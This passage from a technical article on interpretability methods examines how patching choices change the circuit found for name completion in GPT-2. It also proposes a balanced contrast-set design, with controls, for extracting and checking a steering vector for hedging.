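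The circuit finds the names, discards the one that repeats and outputs the other. *Previous token heads* copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "and". At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* and *induction heads* detect that the name has occurred before and record where. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the *name mover heads* attend less to "John". These heads then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two *negative name mover heads* make the correct answer less likely, and eight backup heads take over the copying if the regular name movers stop working.

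To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Every ordinary sentence in the task repeats a name, so averages over those sentences would have preserved that information and helped the circuit. With the three-name averages, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's score difference.

The averages still preserved what the two kinds of sentence had in common, such as grammar and the fact that a name comes next. Wang and colleagues also left the MLPs out of their search, although the model could not do the task after they removed all the MLPs beyond the first layer. The 26 heads are therefore only the part of the model that selects the right name, and the model needs other components to produce one.

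### Changing one name in the sentence

A researcher could change only the second "John", replacing it with "Mary" or "Alice". In the *Mary version*, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", a name still repeats and the answer becomes "John". In the *Alice version*, "When John and Mary went to the store, Alice gave a drink to", no name repeats, and either "John" or "Mary" would fit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reverses the roles of the two names, as in the Mary version, while *Circuit Condensation* (2026) brings in a third name, as in the Alice version.

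| Property | Mary version | Alice version |
|---|---|---|
| The words up to "store" | same as the original | same as the original |
| A name should come next | same | same |
| A name repeats | same | changes |
| Which name repeats, and where it first stood | changes | no longer applies |
| Correct answer | changes to "John" | no single answer |

From the jobs of the heads, we can work out which ones should have an effect.

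| Component | Mary version | Alice version |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads, at the word "and" | cancel | cancel |
| Duplicate token and induction heads | reveal where the repeated name first stood, but not that a name repeats | can reveal both |
| S-inhibition heads | can have an effect | can have an effect |
| Name movers and negative name movers | can have an effect | can have an effect |
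| Components that call for a name of any kind | cancel | cancel |

The previous token heads are the clearest case of overmatching. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at "and" cannot depend on a name that comes later. These activations are identical in all three sentences, and copying them from one sentence to another has exactly zero effect. Yet the induction heads need the information at "and" to detect the repetition. A researcher would have to change one of the earlier words to reveal the heads that put that information there.

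The duplicate token heads are probably only partly overmatched. Wang and colleagues think these heads signal a repetition by writing the position of the earlier name, and that position differs between the original and the Mary version. The signal would cancel completely only if it showed that some name had repeated, regardless of which one.

Components that raise the scores of names in general go undetected for two reasons. Their activations hardly differ between the sentences, and even if they did, raising the scores of both names equally would leave $L$ unchanged. Zhang and Nanda consider the second an advantage of the score difference, since such components do not help to choose between the names.

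### Which heads each replacement finds

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the choice of replacement affects the result. They restored one head at a time in 500 sentences and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. One replacement was the Mary version. Another added random noise to the representation of the second "John", which, like the Alice version, removes the repetition. A third kept the second "John" but replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names.

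| Heads in the circuit | Mary version | Noise on the second "John" | Random names in the first clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Induction (2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S-inhibition (4) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Name mover (3) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative name mover (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Of these 13 heads, the Mary version found 7, noise found 8 and the random names found 5. Together they found 10. Neither of the two previous token heads passed the threshold in any test.

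The Mary version missed both duplicate token heads, as we would expect if part of their signal cancelled. The evidence is modest, because the noise version found only one of them, and a head below the threshold may still have some effect. A few strong heads also raise the standard deviation, which makes weaker ones harder to find.

Noise has a drawback too. On ordinary sentences, the name movers gave "Mary" an average of 58% of their attention. The Mary version kept this pattern with the names' roles swapped, but under noise the two names received 26% and 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full score difference in the Mary version but only about half of it under noise, so the noise had evidently disturbed other parts of the mechanism. By two of three measures, noise also made another head that detects repetition look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this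 head helps.

The S-inhibition heads are missing from the last column for a different reason, probably the direction of copying. With random names, the replacement might read "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to". Restoring the S-inhibition heads steers the name movers away from the first name, so they copy "Bob". They cannot copy "Mary", because "Mary" is no longer in the prompt. Wang and colleagues copied in the other direction, from sentences with random names into the original, and found that the S-inhibition heads had a clear effect. A head can therefore differ between two prompts and matter for the answer, but still score close to zero.

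The measure of success also affects which heads are found. When Zhang and Nanda used the probability of "Mary" instead of the score difference, the Mary version revealed only one of the negative name movers. The replacement had already reduced that probability to about 3%, which left little room for a head to lower it further.

### Machinery that never varies

In a trained model, nobody knows the complete circuit in advance, so it is hard to prove that a method has missed something. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) used tiny transformers whose weights come from a program that researchers wrote, so the correct circuit is known. One of these transformers computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x.

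The model's attention head depends on the position of each character. Position information is the same for every text of a given length, so replacing it with the activation from another text of that length changes nothing, and a search by patching leaves out the connection that carries it. Setting the activation to zero destroys the information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. An earlier study used the circuit found by zeroing as the correct answer and reported that three automatic search methods failed to recover it. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that patching should find, all three methods recovered that circuit perfectly.

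Setting activations to zero does not always solve this problem. Zero is an arbitrary value that a trained model may never produce, and Wang and colleagues found that using it gave noisy results. Miller and colleagues recommend zeroing activations if the circuit should include the components that make the model output a name at all. For studying how the model selects between names, they recommend replacing activations with their averages over related sentences.

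They also retested the name-completion circuit. It kept from less than 0% to more than 100% of the model's score difference, compared with the original 87%, depending on which activations they replaced, with what values and at which tokens. It did better on sentences that name the giver first, as in the example here, than on those that name the recipient first. Results also varied widely between individual sentences under a single method, so the circuit can fail to explain many sentences even when its average is good.

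### Whether circuits survive new prompts

In more recent studies, researchers search for circuits automatically and describe them as sets of connections between components. To compare two circuits, they divide the number of shared connections by the number that appear in either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) used this measure to compare circuits from three small models on simple language tasks, including name completion. The average overlap was 0.56 when they resampled the prompts and 0.80 when they paraphrased them. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8.

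Part of this instability may come from poor circuits. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the name-completion circuits from seven search settings had 3 to 12 connections, and their predictions differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits fail at the task, low overlap between them is weak evidence about how the model performs it.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, are more pessimistic about changes in wording. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt and found that different sentence templates activated different circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups with almost no overlap. A better scoring method made circuits more stable when new sentences followed the same template, but did not remove the differences between templates. *Finding Interpretable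 Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) used another search method and also found that circuits depend on the template.

This does not necessarily contradict the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases, because Méloux and colleagues averaged over many prompts before selecting a circuit, which can smooth out differences between individual prompts. For steering, Wu and colleagues' results suggest that components found with one template may not control the behaviour in another. In one of their examples, an intervention that should have encouraged plural verbs encouraged singular ones.

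*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports the most extensive test of name completion so far, covering 15,840 combinations of search settings on GPT-2 small. About half produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Of the circuits, 48% lay mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones. Keeping the type of replacement prompt constant hardly made the descriptions of the circuits more consistent. Keeping the measure of success constant helped more, but the descriptions still differed in 59% of pairs.

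The 4% figure exaggerates the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Two circuits at these extremes can overlap by at most 0.1%, even if the larger contains the smaller, and about 18% of all pairs combined these two sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the choice between early, middle and late layers still differed in 27% of pairs, which is a substantial disagreement. "Early" and "late", which Mahale regards as contradictory explanations, could also be two parts of one mechanism, since the circuit of Wang and colleagues has duplicate token heads in the earliest layers and name movers near the end.

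According to Mahale's summary, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation. Mahale's own circuits do not fit this explanation well, because the sets of sentences they got right overlapped hardly more than chance would predict. In models that process proteins, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) found that several kinds of replacement recovered a common core for detecting repeats, and that the choice of replacement affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism.

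Which connections belong to a circuit thus remains unsettled, even for this much-studied sentence. The evidence for whole heads is better, because every head that Zhang and Nanda found was already in the circuit of Wang and colleagues. The replacements therefore gave different lists that were incomplete but compatible. Most of these results come from small models and tasks with one-word answers, and circuits for refusal or deception may well be less stable.

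### Using several replacements

Loosening the match between prompts does not fully solve overmatching. If the replacement were "The stock market fell on Monday because of", heads that track names, commas or clauses could all have an effect, alongside the heads that choose between "John" and "Mary". The Mary version avoids those extra effects but hides components that handle whatever the two sentences share. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes for exploring what each component does, and a wide range of changes for confirming that a proposed circuit is complete.

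Researchers can also combine several small changes to answer a question that no single change could. Wang and colleagues tested whether the S-inhibition heads lead the name movers to avoid a particular name ("John") or a particular place (the first name in the sentence). Both change at once in the Mary version, so they built sentences in which the two signals vary separately and copied the output of all four S-inhibition heads from those sentences into the original. The table shows the resulting score difference between the correct name and the other one.

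| Signal about the name | Original place | Other place |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The Mary version is the bottom right cell, where the wrong name outscores the right one by almost as much as it trailed before. Changing only the place, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", lowers the score difference by 4.54. Changing only the name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", lowers it by 1.78. The two drops sum to 6.32, close to the 6.71 drop in the Mary version, so the signals hardly interact and place accounts for roughly 70% of the effect. A researcher who tested only the Mary version would measure the total effect but couldn't tell how much came from each signal.

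A name repeats in all of these sentences, so they can't show whether the repetition itself matters. The Alice version could test this, and so could an extra sentence that makes both names repeat. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary's good day before the part where John gives the drink. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead.

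The same limits apply to a direction built from pairs like the Mary version. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) computed the mean difference within such pairs at the second name, in models from several families. This direction identified the correct answer almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.99) but did not reliably control the model's answer. This may be because the names change from pair to pair, so the signal about the name averages out and mainly the signal about its position remains. A larger set of directions at the same token, which could hold both signals, was enough on its own to reproduce the model's choice on 95% to 100% of prompts.

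## How to build and check a better contrast set

Wang and colleagues separated the repeated name from its place in the sentence by writing prompts for the combinations that a single pair leaves out. Researchers can build contrast sets for steering in the same way, using the procedure proposed below. They have used most of its steps separately, but the whole sequence is untested.

1. Name the behaviour and its rival explanations.
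2. Decide which features are causes of the behaviour, which are consequences and which are bystanders.
3. Fill every combination of the behaviour and its main rivals.
4. Balance format, length, topic and answer position.
5. Try to tell the two halves apart from the text alone.
6. Extract the direction or the ranking of components.
7. Freeze it and retest it on texts with different surface features.
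8. Repeat the search with independently written texts, and report how far the top-ranked components overlap.

For example, models tend to hedge ("I think", "possibly") when a question is hard, so a vector for hedging may partly represent the question's difficulty.

### Rival explanations for a hedging vector

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) built such a vector in three open models. They had each model answer factual questions, used a larger model to rate how much doubt the answers expressed, and selected the questions with the most and the least hedged answers. The vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the question. Adding it made answers more hedged. Vectors from three question sets pointed in similar directions from the middle layers onwards.

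The two groups contain different questions, and those in the hedged group are probably harder. This would be true in all three collections, so the agreement between their vectors doesn't rule out that they represent difficulty. Models can represent difficulty. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe's scores still tracked difficulty after controls for prompt length and topic.

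Besides difficulty, another rival is the model's own doubt, which can differ from the doubt it expresses. Semantic entropy is one measure of the model's own doubt, and it is high when repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that semantic entropy rose with difficulty in all eight runs that measured it. In Llama, Ji and colleagues found that semantic entropy and expressed doubt had correlations of only 0.05 to 0.59, depending on the collection.

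In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers were also wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%). If a contrast set sorted these answers by hedging, the error rates of its two sides would differ by about 24 percentage points, so the vector would include about a quarter of any effect of being wrong.

Ambiguity can also make a model hedge. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) describes a model that was asked for the birth year of the current Dalai Lama. After the researchers added a vector for ambiguity, the model called the question slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title. When a contrast mixes several possible causes, *Contrastive Projection* (2026) recommends building a separate direction for each cause and adding each one alone to see which changes the output.

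### Causes, consequences and bystanders

The right treatment of a feature depends on how it relates to the behaviour.

| Feature | Relation to hedging | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question | cause | balance |
| The model's own doubt | cause | balance as far as possible, and measure what remains |
| Ambiguity of the question | cause | leave out at first, then use as a test |
| Wrong answer | shares a cause, difficulty | balance |
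| Length of the reply | consequence | equalise by rewriting |
| Topic, format, position of the answer | bystander | equal shares in both halves |

Balancing question difficulty, a cause of hedging, is correct here because the aim is a vector that changes how the model words its answer, regardless of how difficult the question is for it. In a study of how difficulty leads to hedging, the same balancing would be overmatching because it would remove the effect being studied.

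Differences caused by the behaviour under study need a different precaution. Hedged replies, for example, are usually longer than assertive ones. Discarding the long hedged replies to equalise length would introduce selection bias, because it would keep replies with a quick "perhaps" and drop those that explain their doubt. A researcher can avoid this by adding neutral words to the assertive replies instead.

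### Twelve cells and 960 texts

The main set uses 80 questions at each of three levels of difficulty. The researcher measures difficulty by how many other models get a question wrong, since the target model's own error rate would be too closely related to its doubt. Each question receives four prewritten replies, one for each combination of right or wrong and hedged or assertive. This gives 12 cells (3 × 2 × 2) of 80 texts each, or 960 texts.

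| Level | Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | What is the capital of France? | Paris | Lyon |
| Medium | Where did Australia's parliament meet before it moved to Canberra? | Melbourne | Sydney |
| Hard | Who won the Tour de France in 1931? | Antonin Magne | André Leducq |

For the easy question, one hedged reply is "I could be mistaken, but I think it is Paris", and the assertive reply paired with it is "The answer to the question you asked me is Paris". Both replies have ten words and end in "Paris". Each hedged cell uses eight hedging phrases, ten times each.

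Half of the questions in every cell are ordinary chat messages and half are four-option quiz questions, and both formats draw equally on four topics. At each level, the right answer appears equally often in each of the four positions. Devbunova's experiment, which crossed context with format, shows why both formats need to appear in both halves of the contrast.

The size of the proposed set is based on how many pairs a steering vector needs to become stable. Braun found that, for most of 36 datasets, a steering vector computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, so this result is somewhat optimistic. The proposed set has 160 pairs at each level, although they come from only 80 questions.

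Ji and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the question, before the reply begins. The researcher can't do that here because every question appears in both halves, so the activations at that token are identical and their difference is zero. The researcher instead reads them at the end of the reply. This gives a vector for a hedged reply but not for the decision to hedge. Finding a vector for the decision requires different questions, or different instructions, in the two halves.

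### Looking for giveaways in the wording

Before extracting a vector, the researcher trains a classifier using only the words, punctuation and length of each text. The classifier would easily learn the hedging phrases themselves, so the researcher trains it on replies with four of the phrases and tests it on replies with the other four. A high score means that the phrases share cues. In the example above, the hedged reply contains a comma and the word "I", and its partner contains neither. If most hedges have this form, the vector may represent first-person speech.

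*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how such a baseline can change a conclusion. A probe on the models' activations predicted whether a model would answer correctly, but it beat the best prediction from the question's wording and category by only about 3 percentage points. Within single categories, the results were consistent with the probe having no advantage. When the probe instead predicted whether a model would refuse or make something up, it beat a word-based classifier by 7.4 points.

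A score near 0.5 rules out only the cues that the classifier can use. A simple word count would miss sarcasm, for example.

### Averaging within difficulty levels

For each level $k$, the researcher subtracts the average activation on assertive replies from the average on hedged ones, then averages the three differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\big(\bar h_{\text{hedged},k} - \bar h_{\text{assertive},k}\big).$$

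In the main set, this equals the ordinary difference of means because all the cells are the same size. The three differences are still worth comparing, because if they point in different directions, hedging interacts with difficulty and a single vector summarises hedging poorly.

The formula matters more for a second set, made from replies the model wrote itself. Suppose the researcher collects 600 replies, with these counts.

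| Level | Hedged | Assertive |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 200 |
| Medium | 80 | 80 |
| Hard | 200 | 20 |

Let $u$ be the effect of hedging and $d$ the effect of a hard question compared with an easy one, with medium questions halfway between. The hedged average then contains $0.8\,d$ and the assertive average $0.2\,d$, so the ordinary difference of means is $u + 0.6\,d$. If $d$ is perpendicular to $u$ and three times as long, this difference has a cosine similarity of 0.49 with $u$. Taking the difference within each difficulty level and then averaging across levels removes $d$ completely. However, the variance of the estimate is 2.25 times that of the ordinary difference, because cells with 20 replies count as much as those with 200.

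Three levels are coarse, and the hedged replies may still come from the harder questions within each. Comparing replies to the same question avoids this. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows how much this can matter for probes that predict from a model's first few tokens whether it will solve a maths problem. Such a probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems but only 0.496, about chance, between attempts at the same problem. In a separate analysis, a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the attempt reached 0.873.

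Bulut explains this by splitting the AUROC into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of comparisons that pair a success with a failure on the same problem. The standard design uses one attempt per problem, so $\lambda$ is zero. A high score is then not enough to show that a probe detects anything about individual attempts, because problem difficulty alone could produce it. However, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states could distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question, although across questions they added little information beyond difficulty.

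### Freezing the vector and changing the texts

The researcher now keeps the vector fixed and uses it to score new texts. The most informative texts are hedged replies to easy questions and assertive replies to hard ones. The hedged replies should score higher if the vector represents hedging, and the assertive replies should score higher if it represents difficulty.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used this kind of test to separate an answer's correctness from the model's own judgement of it. Lu built a vector from either maths problems or questions about films, by subtracting the average activation on wrong answers from the average on right ones, and tested it on the other subject. In all eight comparisons, the vector ranked wrong answers that the model had accepted above right answers that the model had rejected. The vector had therefore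 mostly followed the model's judgement, although it was built only from correctness labels.

Further tests change one surface feature at a time, as Gao and colleagues did with the meanings of answer letters. They could use unfamiliar hedges ("don't quote me on this"), ambiguous questions or another language. The researcher can also ask the steered model for its confidence as a percentage. If steering adds "perhaps" to the replies but leaves the percentages unchanged, the vector probably affects only wording. The confidence vector in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) was meant to capture more than hedging, so the researchers verified that none of the answers used to build it contained words like "maybe".

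A component can pass one of these tests and still affect some inputs more than others. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) took 20 features linked to uncertainty in controlled stories and strengthened them on new items. The model expressed more doubt on improbable items as the features grew stronger, but on probable items the shift was small and stopped growing immediately.

The tests should include the kind of output that the vector is meant to change. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose layers and strengths for seven behaviours in four models, then kept those settings fixed. On new multiple-choice questions, the average effect barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.124. In written answers, the sycophancy vectors still worked in both directions, but the hallucination vectors raised hallucination whether Raj added or subtracted them.

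Side effects between two traits also need testing in both directions. In a small Gemma model, Ong and colleagues found that steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A hedging vector could therefore make answers less complete, even if a thoroughness vector increases both hedging and completeness.

### Overlap between independent searches

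In the last step, someone who has not seen the first contrast set writes a second one from the same definition of hedging, using new questions and phrases. The researcher repeats the search with the second set and compares the top-ranked components from the two searches. Suppose each search selects 48 of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random lists of that size would share about two heads. If the two searches share 24, their overlap is 24/72, or 0.33, using the same measure as for circuits (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists).

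Chance is too low a standard for this comparison, because some components affect almost everything the model does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that the circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when described as sets of heads and MLPs. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The overlap for hedging should therefore exceed the overlap between hedging and an unrelated behaviour, such as a preference for formal language.

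The search method and the size of the components also affect the result. The circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, which was lower than the overlap between circuits that one method found for different tasks. For a typical task, 88.6% of the heads and MLPs in a single example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples, compared with 3.9% of individual neurons. Low overlap is therefore less surprising between lists of neurons than between lists of heads.

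Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers also resample their original texts many times, repeat the whole search on each resample and report how much the result varies. This measures sampling noise, but it can't expose a nuisance feature that runs through the entire set, because every resample will contain it too. *Certified Circuits* (2026) calls this larger problem dataset-to-circuit instability, in which the circuit changes with the dataset that defines the concept.

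Steering vectors built from different contrast sets can point in different directions and still work. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors for the same cue in a Gemma model. Two vectors from different question collections and one from pooled data had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.91. A vector from a fourth source matched none of them but still transferred to another collection. It came from a much earlier layer, which may explain the mismatch.

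### Removing nuisance features after extraction

Researchers often inherit a contrast set that they can't rebuild, so several methods are designed to clean the vector instead. In October 2026, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues tested one of these methods in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by deliberately creating a nuisance feature. For ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, they built vectors either from texts with their natural mix of topics or from texts of which about 90% shared one topic. Each reply's score, from 0 to 2, combines how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

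| Vector | Texts | Score | Cosine with the topic direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | natural mix | 0.565 | |
| Mean-centred | 90% one topic | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Contrastive covariance | 90% one topic | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Known topic direction removed | 90% one topic | 0.583 | |

The mean-centred vector is the concept's average activation minus the average over all concepts. Contrastive covariance steering starts from this vector and keeps only the part that lies along certain directions. To find them, it looks for unit vectors $w$ that maximise

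$$w^\top S_t\,w - r\,\overline{w^\top S_c\,w}.$$

$S_t$ describes how far the target concept's activations spread from the common centre, $S_c$ does the same for another concept, and the bar denotes an average over the other concepts. A direction scores well if the target's activations spread along it and the other concepts' activations do not. $r$ sets the penalty for the other concepts' spread. The method needs no topic labels, because texts about other concepts also vary in topic.

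It therefore depends on those other texts. In the example where format has three times the effect of the behaviour, suppose all the target's texts are exam questions. If half of the texts for many other concepts are also exam questions, the mean-centred vector is (1, 1.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the behaviour. Keeping the single best direction raises this to 0.81 at $r = 1$ and above 0.99 at $r = 10$. But if none of the other texts are exam questions, nothing penalises format. The vector is then (1, 3), and its cosine similarity with the behaviour stays at 0.32 for any $r$, so someone still has to add texts for the empty cell.

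### When projection removes the behaviour too

Removing a direction from a vector, or *projecting it out*, also removes the part of the behaviour that lies along that direction. If the behaviour's direction and the removed direction have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the behaviour's component of the vector keeps 80% of its length. At 0.9, it keeps 44%.

Projecting out a badly estimated nuisance direction can make a vector worse. If a researcher estimates difficulty from the 600 replies above by subtracting the average for easy questions from the average for hard ones, the result is $d + 0.82\,u$, because about 91% of the hard replies are hedged and only 9% of the easy ones are. If $d$ and $u$ are perpendicular and equally long, the original vector, $u + 0.6\,d$, has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with hedging. Projecting out the estimated difficulty direction lowers the similarity to 0.77 and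 leaves the vector with a negative difficulty component. To estimate $d$ correctly, the researcher would have to compare hard and easy questions separately among hedged and assertive replies, which requires the same cells as the better contrast set.

Contrastive covariance steering carries a similar risk if the comparison concepts resemble the target. Xenos and colleagues tested it on 20 AxBench concepts and found that the score was highest with 20 comparison concepts and fell with 50. They suggest that larger pools may bring in noise or related concepts. If the target is hedging and the pool includes modesty or caution, the method could penalise part of the intended signal.

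### Denoising and automatic construction

*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to filter the activations. The method ranks the autoencoder's features by how much their average activity differs between positive and negative texts, keeps the top $k$, sets the rest to zero and recomputes the vector. With $k = 1{,}000$ in Llama-3.1-8B, this improved difference-of-means steering for five of six behaviours. For sycophancy, steering raised the share of matching replies by 22 percentage points with filtering and 16 without it. With $k = 5{,}000$, three behaviours improved and three got worse. Each test had only 50 prompts, so one reply accounts for two percentage points.

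Denoising can remove random variation, but it doesn't address confounding. If one half of the contrast set contains more exam questions, a feature for exam format will differ strongly between the halves and rank near the top, so the method will keep it.

Automatic construction improves the texts. *AutoLexSteer* builds vectors that steer a model from one word towards a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". A language model writes pairs of clue lists for a guessing game. Each list mixes clues that fit both words, such as "money" and "finance", with clues that fit only one, such as "teller" or "bonds". Four filters then remove pairs whose lists give away the answer or differ in length by more than two tokens, pairs that fail further checks by the same language model, pairs that the steered model's activations don't separate, and near-duplicates. About 130 of 500 candidate pairs remain.

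The shared clues match the halves of each pair by subject, and the vectors had little effect on unrelated sentences. But the separability filter keeps pairs whose halves differ inside the model for any reason, so a nuisance feature would help a pair pass. For hedging, a researcher could use a similar pipeline to write thousands of replies, adding a filter to reject pairs with obvious giveaways in the wording.

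### What random and shuffled directions can rule out

Many studies compare a steering vector with control directions. In November 2026, Raj used three kinds of control at 109 frozen combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength. The learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while all three controls averaged roughly zero effect.

| Control | What it shares with the learned vector | What beating it rules out |
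|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched: random direction of the same length | size of the change to the activations | any push of that size |
| Label-shuffled: positive and negative swapped at random in each pair | texts, extraction method and length | an effect of the texts or method regardless of the labels |
| Disruption-matched: random direction, rescaled | amount of change in next-token predictions on unrelated prompts | general disturbance of the model |

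The effects of shuffled vectors average close to zero, which makes the shuffled control look weaker than it is. Swapping the texts in a pair reverses the sign of their difference, so a shuffled vector is as likely to point against the learned vector as along it, and the opposite effects cancel. In Raj's experiment, the learned vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the norm-matched controls in 96% of cases, but exceeded the same percentile of the shuffled controls in only 72%.

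Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured this directly for a vector against sycophancy in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Of 320 shuffled vectors, 25.3% had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the learned one, and none of 320 random directions did. Four shuffled vectors had a stronger effect than the learned vector, and all four had similarities above 0.80. Shuffling makes the average difference shorter, but rescaling it to the original length restores much of the original direction. Adding more pairs does not automatically solve this. The typical size of the similarity is about

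$$A = \frac{\text{rms}(D_i \cdot \hat v)}{\text{rms}(\|D_i\|)},$$

where $D_i$ is the difference within pair $i$, $\hat v$ is the learned direction scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square. The number of pairs does not appear in it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting $A$ with the result.

None of these controls rules out confounding. If every positive text is an exam question and every negative text is a chat message, each pair's difference is $u + w$ in the simple model without interaction. Shuffling reverses the behaviour and the format together, so both average out over many shuffles. The learned vector would therefore outperform the shuffled control even if its whole effect came from format.

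A stricter control would shuffle the behaviour labels only among texts with the same format. If exam questions made up 90% of the positive texts and 10% of the negative ones, the shuffled vector would on average be $0.64\,u + 0.8\,w$, compared with $u + 0.8\,w$ for the learned one. The control keeps the whole format component, so the learned vector can't outperform it through format alone. If format matches the label on every text, the shuffle returns the original vector, which reveals that format and behaviour are aliased.

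### Cost, artificial texts and unknown confounders

Each yes-or-no feature crossed doubles the number of cells, so crossing ten would make 1,024. The proposed set therefore crosses only hedging, difficulty and correctness, and makes each of the other features equally common on both sides of the contrast. This keeps the other features out of the average difference between the sides, but leaves too few texts to study every interaction.

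Prewritten replies are easy to produce but artificial, as they were in the sycophancy experiments. Few models would say "The answer to the question you asked me is Paris". The model's own replies avoid this problem but give very few examples for some cells. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 11.1% of right answers were hedged, so a researcher would need about 720 right answers to find 80 hedged ones, and probably many more for easy questions. Those 80 may also be unusual, perhaps because the questions are ambiguous. Using both kinds of text is worth the effort because they have different weaknesses. If vectors trained on each kind fail on the other, a researcher could combine both kinds in one training set, as Jayabahu did with ally and rival trials.

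Unknown confounders are the hardest to address. Each question appears in both halves of the main set, so properties of the question cancel, even ones nobody has thought of, but properties that accompany the hedge remain. Hedged replies also sound more polite and modest, for example, and a second author would probably write them that way too. A researcher who suspects such a confounder can add blunt hedges ("No idea, maybe Paris") and courteous assertions ("Happy to help, it is Paris") and run the frozen vector on them.
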